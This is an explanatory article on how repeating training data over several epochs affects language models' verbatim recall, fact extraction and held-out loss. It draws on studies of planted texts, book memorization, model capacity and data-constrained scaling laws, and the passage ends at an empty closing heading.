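# Training on repeated data epochs: when extra passes improve recall of facts but not their use

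## What are training epochs, recall and use of a fact?

An epoch, or pass, is one complete run through a set of training documents. Most large language models built before 2024 were trained with a single pass over their text. Newer ones are often trained on some or all of their text several times, a change that *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) attributes to a shortage of high-quality text. Extra passes make a model better at reproducing the pages it was trained on, but that doesn't necessarily make it better at answering questions about what those pages state.

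### Next-token training

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, but a rare surname may take several. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training runs a document through the model, compares the predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. It then repeats this with more text.

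The quantity that this procedure pushes down is the loss. For a document $x$ of $n$ tokens, Zuo and colleagues write it as

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(x_j \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{j-1}),$$

the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right one. A token predicted with certainty adds nothing to the sum. One that received a probability of one half adds 0.69, and one that received a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9.

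Developers also compute the loss on text they keep out of training. This held-out loss shows whether the model is getting better at predicting new text, not only the documents it was trained on. If the loss on the training documents keeps falling while the held-out loss stalls or rises, the model is overfitting. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on broad text. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter stage on a narrower dataset, such as questions with their answers.

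### Epochs, partial repeats and accidental copies

In the simplest case, full repetition, training goes through the whole corpus $R$ times. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, write this as $D = RU$, where $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $D$ is the total number of training tokens, including repeats. For example, the first training stage in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), a report on two Loopie models, runs for four epochs on about 570 billion unique tokens, for a total of about 2.28 trillion training tokens.

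In partial repetition, a run repeats a small subset of its text many times and uses the rest once. If a fraction $f$ of the $D$ training tokens comes from a subset that training uses $R_{\text{sub}}$ times, Chai and Xiong's formula for the unique text is $U = D(1 - f + f/R_{\text{sub}})$. For example, if a run has 100 billion tokens and a tenth of them come from a subset used ten times, the subset holds one billion tokens, the unique text comes to 91 billion, and the average number of passes is 1.1. That average describes almost none of the documents, since most are used once and a few are used ten times. The more useful figure for partial repetition is the repeat count, the number of times training uses a given document.

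Some repetition in training data is accidental, because web crawls collect the same page month after month and sites copy one another. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that removing exact copies cut its filtered web pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. The developers then removed near-copies too, so that they could deliberately repeat only good documents. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a run that covered 0.89 of an epoch of each source and used no document twice, but its training data still contained near-duplicates shared by two of the web collections. Some passages therefore probably appeared more than once in less than one epoch.

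None of these counts measures how often a *fact* comes up. A model that trains on one encyclopedia article about Abraham Lincoln five times sees his birthplace in the same wording each time, while five articles by different writers give it five wordings. Variety of wording is the number of different formulations in which a fact appears, and developers can increase it by rewriting, which means using a model to restate documents. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the company Poolside repeated the most valuable subsets of data excessively when training its first Laguna model, then reduced the repetition for the second by rephrasing the material.

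### Why builders repeat text

Under the usual recipe for using computing power efficiently, larger models need more training text, but the stock of public human-written text grows more slowly, as Chai and Xiong point out. The shortage is worst for particular kinds of text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) covers three cases in which the wanted text is scarce but ordinary text is practically endless: a language with few documents, a specialized field, and the highest-quality part of the web. Legal limits can also make text scarce. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, was mixed with the aim of repeating any source at most six times in a run of one trillion tokens. When the run was doubled in length on the same mixture, some sources went through as many as 16 passes.

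Scarcity does not explain everything, though. Builders also repeat good text while they have other text sitting unused.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists the planned number of passes over every data source used to train the model Soofi S. For the main phase of pretraining, the team left out more than four trillion available tokens of medium-quality web text and repeated other sources instead. They planned two or three passes over most of the high-quality and synthetic web text, five over English Wikipedia, and 8.4 over a set of top-rated German web pages (the fraction means that some pages had one more pass than others). By their figures, this turned about 12 trillion tokens into a mixture of about 23 trillion, an average of 1.9 passes. The run stopped after roughly 20 trillion, so the actual counts were about an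 eighth below plan. A later phase on the best data made two more passes over English Wikipedia.

Another pass over a good document may be worth more than a first pass over a poor one, which is the reason *Loop the Loopies!* gives for its four epochs. But the *Olmo 3* team avoided repeating any domain more than about four to seven times, because returns shrink quickly after a handful of passes.

### One biography, four tests

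To separate recall from use, researchers need facts that a model can have learned from one known text and nowhere else. Facts about real people rarely qualify. A model that correctly names Lincoln's birthplace may have got the answer from a biography, or it may have been trained on the same question and answer from a quiz page. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and generating a six-sentence biography for each. A program drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer independently at random; only the city of work depended on the employer. It then inserted these details into sentence templates, choosing from about 50 for each sentence.

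Anya Briar Forger, one of the invented people, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, New Jersey. She studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park, California. Her biography gives her birth city in the sentence "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ." There are 67,200 possible birth dates and at least a hundred possible birth cities, so a model would rarely guess either correctly.

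Suppose that a model has trained on Anya's biography. Four tests, in rising order of difficulty, can show what it took from the text:

| Test | What the model receives | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the original sentence | The biography's first sentence, then "She spent her early years in" | Princeton, NJ |
| Finish a reworded sentence | "Anya Briar Forger is a native of" | Princeton, NJ |
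| Answer a direct question | "Where was Anya Briar Forger born?" | Princeton, NJ |
| Combine two facts | "Was Anya Briar Forger born in the state where she worked?" | No |

Completing the original sentence requires verbatim recall, the ability to reproduce training text word for word when given its beginning. The model sees the same tokens that came before the city in training, so a stored string is enough. It can therefore score perfectly whether its weights connect Princeton with Anya or only with that sequence of words. We can't tell these cases apart from the training loss either, because both ways of predicting "Princeton" lower it by the same amount.

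A model tested on a reworded sentence can't rely on having memorized the original wording. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) therefore keep some sentence patterns for each invented person out of training and test the model on those. They count knowing which city is the capital of France as knowledge, and remembering one exact sentence about it as memorization. They also compute the loss only on the tokens that carry the fact, such as the city or the date. Most of a biography is stock phrasing, so a model can greatly lower its average loss by learning the phrasing without learning any of the facts.

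The direct question tests knowledge extraction, which is answering a question about a fact that the model met only in another form. Allen-Zhu and Li count an answer only if it matches the right one exactly. They first fine-tune the model on questions about other invented people, so that it doesn't fail just because the format is unfamiliar. In privacy research, "extraction" means almost the opposite, getting a model to output its training text verbatim. The meaning of "memorized" also varies. Zuo and colleagues call a document memorized when the model's loss on it stays well below what it was at first encounter, whether or not the model could recite it.

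The biography doesn't state the answer to the last question. The model has to recall both places, Princeton in New Jersey and Menlo Park in California, and compare them. Allen-Zhu and Li leave this kind of reasoning to a separate paper. In addition to extraction, "use of a fact" covers applying it, reversing it (who was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996?), comparing it with another fact or combining the two. Scoring these tests takes more care because blind guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right if the answers are evenly split, but gets a birth city right at most about once in a hundred tries.

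### Failing to help and doing harm

The question is which of these four abilities improve when a model trains repeatedly on the same biography in the same words. The answer can differ between tests, and even for a single test, "more passes did not work" can mean two things.

If a model answers 20 of 100 birth-city questions correctly after one pass and still answers 20 after ten, the nine extra passes used computing time without improving extraction, though they may well have improved recall. If it answers only 12 after ten, the extra passes made extraction worse, and the builder should have stopped earlier. People who write about repetition often confuse these two results with each other and with the broader claim that repetition damages the model as a whole. That claim needs separate evidence, such as a rising held-out loss on text unrelated to the birth-city facts.

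If a model answers no questions correctly after one pass over the data and none after ten, that is good evidence that repetition did not help. The result cannot show whether repetition did harm, because a score of zero cannot fall.

Whether repetition appears to help also depends on what it is compared with, and Chai and Xiong set out two comparisons. The first is with a single pass over the same text, which shows whether the extra passes were worthwhile. The second is with an equally long run on fresh text, which shows how much is lost by repeating text instead of using new text. A run of four epochs can beat the single pass and still do worse than the run on fresh text, so a writer who considers only the second comparison may report that repetition hurts. A builder who has run out of fresh text in the language or field that matters can choose only between the options in the first comparison.

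## How much does each extra pass add to word-for-word recall?

Verbatim recall is the easiest of the four tests on Anya Briar Forger's biography, and the one that repetition improves most reliably. In controlled experiments, the first several repeats of a passage add almost nothing to recall, the next few dozen produce nearly all of the gain, and later ones add little. Larger models need fewer repeats before their recall starts to improve quickly.

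### Scoring a continuation

The standard test splits a passage of training text into a prefix and a suffix. The tester gives the model the prefix, lets it continue by choosing the most probable token at each step, and checks whether the output exactly matches the suffix, which is typically 50 tokens long.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, use a finer measure, the probability that the model would produce the exact suffix. They calculate it by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each correct token. If every token gets 90%, the product over 50 tokens is only about 0.5%. They count a passage as memorized when the product reaches 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. As a control, they ran the test on a novel published after the models' training ended. Apart from the copyright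 notice and popular quotations, nothing in it came within many orders of magnitude of the threshold.

The product also ties recall to the loss. If $\ell$ is the average loss over a suffix of $m$ tokens, the probability of reproducing the suffix exactly is

$$p = e^{-m\ell}.$$

For 50 tokens, $p$ reaches 0.1% only when the loss falls to about 0.14. A model can therefore get much better at predicting a passage before it can reproduce any of it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) saw this when they planted texts at known repeat counts in their own models' training data. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's loss on it, but exact matching showed no difference until 16 copies.

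Exact matching also misses copies with small slips. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), Llama 1 13B has a 14% chance of producing the exact continuation of one prefix from *The Great Gatsby*. The model's most probable continuation differs slightly, so the passage fails the standard test. Adding two near-identical continuations raises the total probability to at least 36%. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, including near-copies raises the share of Wikipedia passages that count as memorized from 1.42% to 2.57%.

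### Early evidence from many epochs

A correct continuation doesn't prove that the model stored the passage, because some text is easy to predict. Counterfactual memorization, a measure that Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) defined in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, separates the two by comparing models trained with and without a given document $x$:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S),x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S),x)].$$

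Here $S$ is a random subset of the training documents, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. To estimate the two averages, the researchers trained 400 small models on each of three datasets. Each model trained for 60 epochs on a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300.

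In RealNews, a collection of news articles, models trained on a report about a Texas student's suspension predicted 28 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models not trained on it. For stock option notices written from a template, the difference was less than 4 percentage points.

About 59% of the RealNews examples had memorization scores that rose at every epoch the researchers considered, and none fell by more than noise. The models started to overfit at around epoch 5, so memorization kept growing long after predictions for new text had stopped improving. However, 85% of the scores stayed modest, never rising above 0.2.

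Extra epochs raised the score, but extra copies of a document within the dataset lowered it. Among documents with near-duplicates, the score had a correlation of −0.39 with the number of copies, because models trained without one copy had usually trained on another. The score measures only what a single document contributes, so a famous passage that a model recites perfectly can score close to zero.

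Ishihara and Takahashi (2024), in *Quantifying Memorization and Detecting Training Data of Pre-trained Language Models*, trained a 117-million-parameter model on articles from the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei and saved it after 1, 5, 15, 30 and 60 epochs. They prompted each version with the free openings of 1,000 articles and compared its output with the first sentence behind each article's paywall. The longest exact match was 25 characters after both one and five epochs. It rose to 48 after 15 epochs and did not rise further by epoch 60.

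Those figures describe the single best match at each stage. The average match stayed below one character throughout, and a larger general-purpose model not trained on this corpus did about as well on average. After sixty epochs, the model trained on the newspaper could recite a few of its sentences but not most of its text. Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that much larger models also reproduce more of their training text when trained for more epochs.

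### Books planted at known repeat counts

Repeating a whole dataset gives every passage the same repeat count. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) varied the count within a single run. They trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on about 83 billion tokens, of which 2% came from public-domain books and the rest from educational web pages. Each book passage was 8,192 tokens long, and each group of 500 passages appeared a fixed number of times, between 1 and 128.

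The table gives their results for a 500-token prefix and the next 500 tokens. Overlap is the share of the original's tokens that the output contains in the same order. Two unrelated passages score about 0.18. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, roughly the number of next tokens to which the model gives substantial probability at each step.

| Repeat count | Overlap, 1B model | Overlap, 8B model | Perplexity, 1B model | Perplexity, 8B model |
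|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 26.0 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| 128 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

Each additional repeat raised the larger model's overlap by about 0.012 on average between 8 and 64 repeats, and by about 0.001 between 64 and 128.

The perplexity columns show why recall is delayed at the start. By the eighth repeat the larger model's perplexity had dropped from 16.1 to 3.4, but at 3.4 the chance of producing 50 correct tokens in a row is still less than one in $10^{26}$. At 1.02 it is about one in three. Errors also compound during recall, because the model has to continue from any wrong token it writes, whereas a perplexity test supplies the true preceding text at every step.

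Substantial recall began at about 64 repeats for the smallest model, 32 for the middle one and 16 for the largest. Xu and colleagues extrapolate that a 70-billion-parameter model might need only two or three, though three model sizes are little evidence for that. After 128 repeats, the largest model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 8,000 perfectly for 248 of the 500 passages. After eight repeats, it reproduced 50 tokens perfectly for two of them. An 8-billion-parameter model would therefore recite very little good web text after the two to five passes that builders commonly plan for it, as long as the documents have no other copies in the corpus.

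von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, ran a similar experiment with 3-billion-parameter models and found diminishing returns consistent with a logarithmic curve. On such a curve each doubling of the repeat count adds about the same amount, so going from 64 repeats to 128 buys no more than going from 32 to 64.

Word-for-word recall depends on the rest of the training run as well as the number of repeats. When Wei and colleagues planted the same texts the same number of times in 100 billion and in 500 billion tokens, the model trained on the larger corpus remembered them less well on nearly every test. If all the copies fell in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. If they fell in the last quarter, it recalled more than when they were spread over the whole run. Repeating the whole dataset always puts a document's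 last appearance in the final epoch, which leaves less time for forgetting.

### The offset effect

Each planted book passage filled the model's context window, the stretch of text that a model can process at once, and began at the window's first token. Xu and colleagues found that recall fell sharply when they took the prefix from further into the passage, even if they skipped only the first 64 or 128 tokens. They call this the offset effect. Longer prefixes recovered some of the loss but never all of it, and recall fell about as much in the 8-billion-parameter model as in the 3-billion one.

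Every document also starts with a special marker token, which might have triggered the recall. The researchers retrained the smallest model with that marker hidden, and recall from the start of a passage barely changed, so the opening words were enough to trigger it.

In another run they replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each planted passage with excerpts from other books and repeated only the remainder. After 128 repeats, overlap on the repeated part was still 0.18 in both the smallest and the largest model, no higher than for unrelated text. But the largest model's perplexity on that part had fallen from 82 to 3.6, so it had become much better at predicting the next word even though it couldn't recite the passage.

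With this kind of word-for-word memory, the model can reproduce a sequence of tokens only from one fixed starting point, much as some people can recite a poem only from its first line. If starting elsewhere is enough to prevent recall, a question in different words has even less in common with what the model stored.

The effect is probably weaker for ordinary web text, since copies of a popular book start and stop in different places. A 2026 experiment by von Arx and Dieudonné supports this. They trained one model on passages that were cut into three parts and rearranged, with new cut points at each repeat. It was slower to memorize exact 32-token stretches, but its recall rose roughly in proportion to the repeat count and overtook ordinary training at 128 repeats. It was also better at recovering partial matches, while ordinary training produced more long exact copies.

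The offset effect also helps reconcile two findings about prefix length. In the planted-book study, a short prefix from the very start of a passage worked best for the smaller models. Cooper and colleagues took prefixes from all over each book and found that longer ones helped, sometimes greatly. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, lengthening the prefix from 50 to 800 tokens raised the share of the book that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce in pieces from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

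### How much a model can hold

Extra passes can't add to recall forever, because a model has a limited number of weights in which to store text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate the limit at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models, of up to 20 million parameters, on sequences of random tokens. Random text has no grammar or facts to learn, so any success in predicting it must come from storage. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits of information. To find how much a model had stored, they took the total information in the data and subtracted the bits still needed to encode it with the model's help. The amount stored rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off.

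At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues report that one recent model of that size was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token. Such a model can recite only a tiny part of its training text, however many passes it makes.

Estimates of how much a model can memorize depend on the method. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) got 2 bits per parameter using invented facts that each model saw 1,000 times, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 by training on random labels. Both estimate how much a model holds once it can store no more, and reaching that point takes many passes. In an experiment by Morris and colleagues, a model trained on eight million random sequences for roughly 250 passes stored only a little over half as much as it did with smaller datasets.

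With real text, the models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. Held-out loss then began to fall, which the researchers attribute to the models sharing information between documents to save space. On the largest deduplicated datasets, the models reproduced training passages no more often than unseen ones, so the passages they got exactly right were predictable without memorization. Repetition counteracts this by making the models use more of their limited capacity on some passages, possibly at the expense of other abilities.

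### Whole books in released models

The studies of planted text used small models. To see what happens in larger ones, Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models with publicly available weights. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data, but it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. The model had at least an even chance of reproducing 50-token passages word for word for 43% of that *Harry Potter* novel, compared with 0.12% of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*.

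Given a few opening words, the same model generated a copy of *Harry Potter* with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) also reports that the first sentence of *1984* was enough to generate hundreds of nearly exact pages.

Nobody outside Meta knows how often these books appeared in training, so the results can't be placed on the curve from the planted-book study. Copying on the web probably explains much of why some books were remembered better than others. The best-remembered books were often popular ones, and models from several companies had memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, both containing famous lines that many websites quote. But the number of copies doesn't explain everything, since Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while similar-sized models from DeepSeek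 and Alibaba could reproduce 4% and 6%.

### Recall without use

A model that can recite a text can't always supply its facts from a different prompt. Wei and colleagues tested this by planting biographies in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. After only 16 copies, the model supplied a detail, such as a person's university, with close to 100% accuracy when given all the text that preceded it. It did much worse when given only the person's name.

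A low recall score can also be misleading. The researchers trained another model of the same size on differently worded versions of each biography instead of exact copies, so it had no single text to recite. At high repeat counts, this model was more accurate than the first when the prompt contained only a name.

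## How many passes improve predictions before they start to hurt?

A second pass over the same text usually improves a model's predictions of new text almost as much as an equal amount of fresh text would. Each later pass helps less, and eventually extra passes make the predictions worse. In experiments with models of up to two billion parameters, predictions began to worsen after anywhere from two or three passes to more than 64, depending mostly on how much distinct text the model had per parameter. Repeating only a small part of the data is a separate risk, because a few million tokens seen a hundred times or more can do damage far out of proportion to their share of the training run.

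### The four-epoch rule

Research on repetition builds on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's held-out loss from its size and the amount of its training data. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from a model that is too small, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. The law assumes that the model trains on each token only once.

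Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, dropped that assumption. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters, and replaced $D$ with a smaller quantity that they called effective data:

$$D' = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/R^{*}}\right)\right].$$

The constant $R^{*}$ was about 15. Under the formula, two passes then count as 1.97 times the unique text, four as 3.7 times and sixteen as 10.5 times. This multiple never exceeds 16, however long training continues.

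In the experiments behind the formula, the largest model's held-out loss was only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. With training length held fixed, models with 4.2 billion parameters scored about equally well on 19 language tasks for up to roughly four epochs, and then their scores started to drop. Four epochs became a widely cited limit, as Zuo and colleagues note, although Muennighoff and colleagues reported meaningful gains up to about 16.

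Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) reported much worse results in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*. They trained three sizes of T5, a model that learns by filling in masked stretches of text, for the same number of steps on about 34 billion tokens used once, 537 million used 64 times, or 134 million used 256 times. Repetition made predictions worse, especially for larger models. The largest model trained on 134 million tokens did worse than the middle-sized model trained on 537 million.

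Xue and colleagues also tested why model size mattered. Repetition did less harm to a model that used each of its layers twice, and so did the same amount of computation with half the parameters. Adding computation without adding parameters made no clear difference. A small sample of Wikipedia degraded the models about as much as a sample of ordinary web text repeated just as heavily, so good data didn't protect them.

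These results don't contradict the four-epoch finding, since the smallest number of repeated passes Xue and colleagues tried was 64. But the two papers gave builders no way to work out a safe number of passes for a model of a different size.

### What a repeated token is worth

Chai and Xiong looked for such a rule by comparing repeated runs with a single pass over the same text and with an equally long run on fresh text. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, on web text for 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs, with total training budgets of 5 to 300 tokens per parameter. For each size they also trained single-pass models on different amounts of text, to find how much fresh text would have produced a given loss.

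Suppose that a repeated run, with $D = RU$ training tokens in total, ends with the loss that one pass over $U_{\text{eq}}$ fresh tokens would have produced. The value of a repeated token is

$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}.$$

An $\eta$ of 1 means the repeats were as good as fresh text, and 0 means they were worthless. For example, a model with about 59 million parameters made two passes over 25 billion tokens and ended with the loss expected from 46.2 billion fresh tokens. The 25 billion repeated tokens therefore helped as much as 21.2 billion fresh ones would have, so $\eta$ was 0.85. That figure is imprecise because extra data hardly changes the loss at this point. An error of 0.002 in the measured loss, about the size of the noise between runs, would put $\eta$ anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

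On average, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens at every training budget. Tokens in later epochs were worth less, especially when the budget was small. After eight epochs, the average repeated token gave no benefit or made predictions worse at 5 training tokens per parameter, but was still worth about 0.65 of a fresh token at 300 tokens per parameter.

Chai and Xiong also measured the excess loss, $\Delta L$, which is the repeated run's loss minus the loss of an equally long run on fresh text. They give losses in bits per byte, dividing the model's total error by the length of the text in bytes, so that the result doesn't depend on how the text splits into tokens. Their models typically scored around 1 bit per byte. Across all sizes and budgets, the excess loss followed

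$$\Delta L = 0.0203\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = (R-1)\frac{N}{U}.$$

$z$ is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Since the exponent is close to 1, the penalty roughly doubles if the number of extra epochs doubles, the model doubles in size, or the number of unique tokens halves. In this formula, $N$ includes the embeddings, the table of numbers the model uses to represent each token in its vocabulary.

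Finally, they defined a critical epoch count, $R_c$, as the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average. It barely depended on model size. It grew slowly with the training budget per parameter:

$$R_c \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}.$$

Suppose a model with 300 million parameters, not counting embeddings, makes four passes over 1.5 billion unique tokens. It has five unique tokens per parameter and makes three extra passes, so $z = 3/5 = 0.6$. The excess loss is about 0.012 bits per byte, or roughly 1% of the total. The run has 6 billion training tokens, or 20 per parameter, which gives a critical count of about 5.5, so four passes are a reasonable choice. Eight passes would raise the excess loss to about 0.029. Doubling the training tokens per parameter would also raise the critical count, but only to about 6.5, so the average repeat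 would be worth less than half a fresh token.

Larger corpora can be repeated more times before predictions get worse. By the same formulas, a model with 8 billion parameters making four passes over 570 billion unique tokens would have a penalty of less than 0.001 bits per byte, too small to detect in these experiments, and its critical count would be above ten. This extrapolates the formulas to a model more than twenty times larger than any used to fit them.

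### When extra passes make the loss rise

More passes can still help a model after its critical count, because a repeated token worth a third of a fresh one still improves predictions. To find where the loss starts to rise, Chai and Xiong trained eight models, from 14 million to 2 billion parameters, on the same billion unique tokens for up to 32 or more epochs. The table shows the change in held-out loss, in bits per byte, compared with one pass over the same text. Negative numbers are improvements.

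| Model size | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs | 16 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 million | −0.041 | −0.068 | −0.083 | −0.090 | −0.094 |
| 252 million | −0.048 | −0.077 | −0.085 | −0.076 | −0.056 |
| 2 billion | −0.065 | −0.090 | −0.045 | +0.120 | +0.496 |

The largest model improved the most from a second pass but was also hurt the most by many passes. Its loss was lowest at about 3.6 epochs, compared with 7.9 for the 252-million-parameter model and 15.3 for the 127-million-parameter model. The three smallest models showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 epochs. For the 252-million-parameter model, 32 epochs were worse than 8 but still better than 1.

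### Why studies disagreed about model size

In this experiment, larger models tolerated less repetition, as Xue and colleagues had found. The pattern changes if the amount of unique text grows with the model. Chai and Xiong trained seven models, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. On web text, the best number of epochs was between 3.7 and 4.4 at every size.

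In another set of runs, every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter in total, and half of those tokens came from a subset repeated eight times. This time repetition hurt larger models slightly less. On web text, the excess loss fell from 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters to 0.022 at 1.2 billion.

$z$ explains the direction of all three results. When the unique text stays fixed, $z$ rises in proportion to model size. If the 300-million-parameter model in the worked example doubled in size while its text stayed the same, $z$ would rise from 0.6 to 1.2 and the excess loss from 0.012 to about 0.025. If the text doubled too, neither would change. Larger models had a small advantage in the last experiment because embeddings make up a smaller share of a large model, so $z$ fell slightly as the models grew.

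The older reports fit the same pattern. Muennighoff and colleagues' largest model made three extra passes over about five unique tokens per parameter, so its $z$ was also about 0.6 and its penalty should have been small. Xue and colleagues held the text fixed while the model grew, and used far more passes. Their middle-sized model made 256 passes over 134 million tokens, which put $z$ above 1,000. That is well outside the formula's range, but such a run is unlikely to do well.

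### Formulas that can't predict harm

Muennighoff and colleagues' formula fails for heavily repeated runs because it only discounts repeated tokens, and it would need a separate term to account for damage. Even if every repeat were worthless, the formula would predict at most the loss of a single pass over the unique text. Of the 80 repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check directly, 21 ended up worse than a single pass, one of them by 3.21 bits per byte.

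Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, had already proposed one. Their simplest version keeps the Chinchilla law, counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and adds a penalty:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(RU)^{\beta}} + P\,(R-1)\frac{N}{U}.$$

The penalty contains the same quantity $z$, so repeated tokens keep reducing the error from having too little data while increasing the overfitting penalty. The formula fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' published runs better than the original formula did. The constant $P$ depends on the training recipe. Stronger weight decay, a common way of keeping a model's weights small, cut $P$ by about 70%.

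The formulas lead to different advice about how to use extra computing power on a fixed body of text. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended putting slightly more of it into extra epochs than into a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs once enough computing power is available. They tested this by training the model each formula recommended on 500 million unique tokens, with the same amount of computing power. Their formula's model, with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs, reached a perplexity of 17.7, where lower is better. The older formula's model, with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, reached 19.3.

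Lovelace and colleagues traced the older advice to Muennighoff and colleagues' use of single-pass constants from someone else's experiments, which fit their own single-pass runs poorly. After Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants, the apparent reason to prefer small models almost disappeared. Chai and Xiong's results fall in between. They suggest that model size and epochs should grow together until the epoch count approaches $R_c$. After that, further gains would have to come from models larger than those they tested, with fewer than five training tokens per parameter, which is where Lovelace and colleagues' advice applies.

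*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also estimates the value of a repeated token, for models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. It finds that this value falls as the number of tokens per parameter rises, whereas Chai and Xiong found that it increases. They point out that the other estimate comes from inverting a fitted formula, which turns tiny errors in the loss into large errors in $\eta$, and that the models behind it were trained with much stronger weight decay. Neither difference has been shown to explain the disagreement.

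Theory gives some support to the view that more data allows more repetition. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves for linear regression, a much simpler learning problem, that each of the first few epochs helps nearly as much as fresh data would. The benefit then levels off after a number of epochs that grows with the size of the dataset. In one of the cases it covers, that number grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size, so ten times as much data would allow only a few more useful passes.

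### The order and type of text

Two runs with the same model, text and number of passes can end with very different losses. Chai and Xiong replayed each block of data several times in a row before moving to the next, instead of repeating the whole corpus. This raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, whereas reordering the blocks within each epoch changed it by less than 0.01.

A likely reason is that a model learns little from an immediate repeat. Zuo and colleagues found that repeating a passage becomes useful again once the model has partly forgotten it, which for a 100-million-parameter model took between one and five billion tokens of other text. In Chai and Xiong's consecutive runs, the models saw each block several times in a row and then never again.

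Developers often check for overfitting by measuring the gap between a model's loss on new text and its loss on training text, but these runs also show that this gap can mislead. Replaying blocks consecutively made a model with 511 million parameters worse at predicting new text, yet the gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.005 bits per byte because the model also did badly on the training text.

The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. When a model of about 59 million parameters was trained on 200 million tokens of computer code, its loss had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum by the sixteenth epoch. The same model trained on books showed no rise. Repetition generally hurt more on text with less varied tokens.

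*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) also finds no universal limit. Its experiments kept each specialized kind of text at a fixed share of the training mixture and replaced unique tokens with repeated ones. Repeated mathematical text could largely substitute for fresh mathematical text. Two passes over Wikipedia did little harm, but heavier repetition made predictions much worse. Model developers like to repeat Wikipedia because of its quality, so a limit found for another source may not apply to it.

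### Repeating a small part of the data

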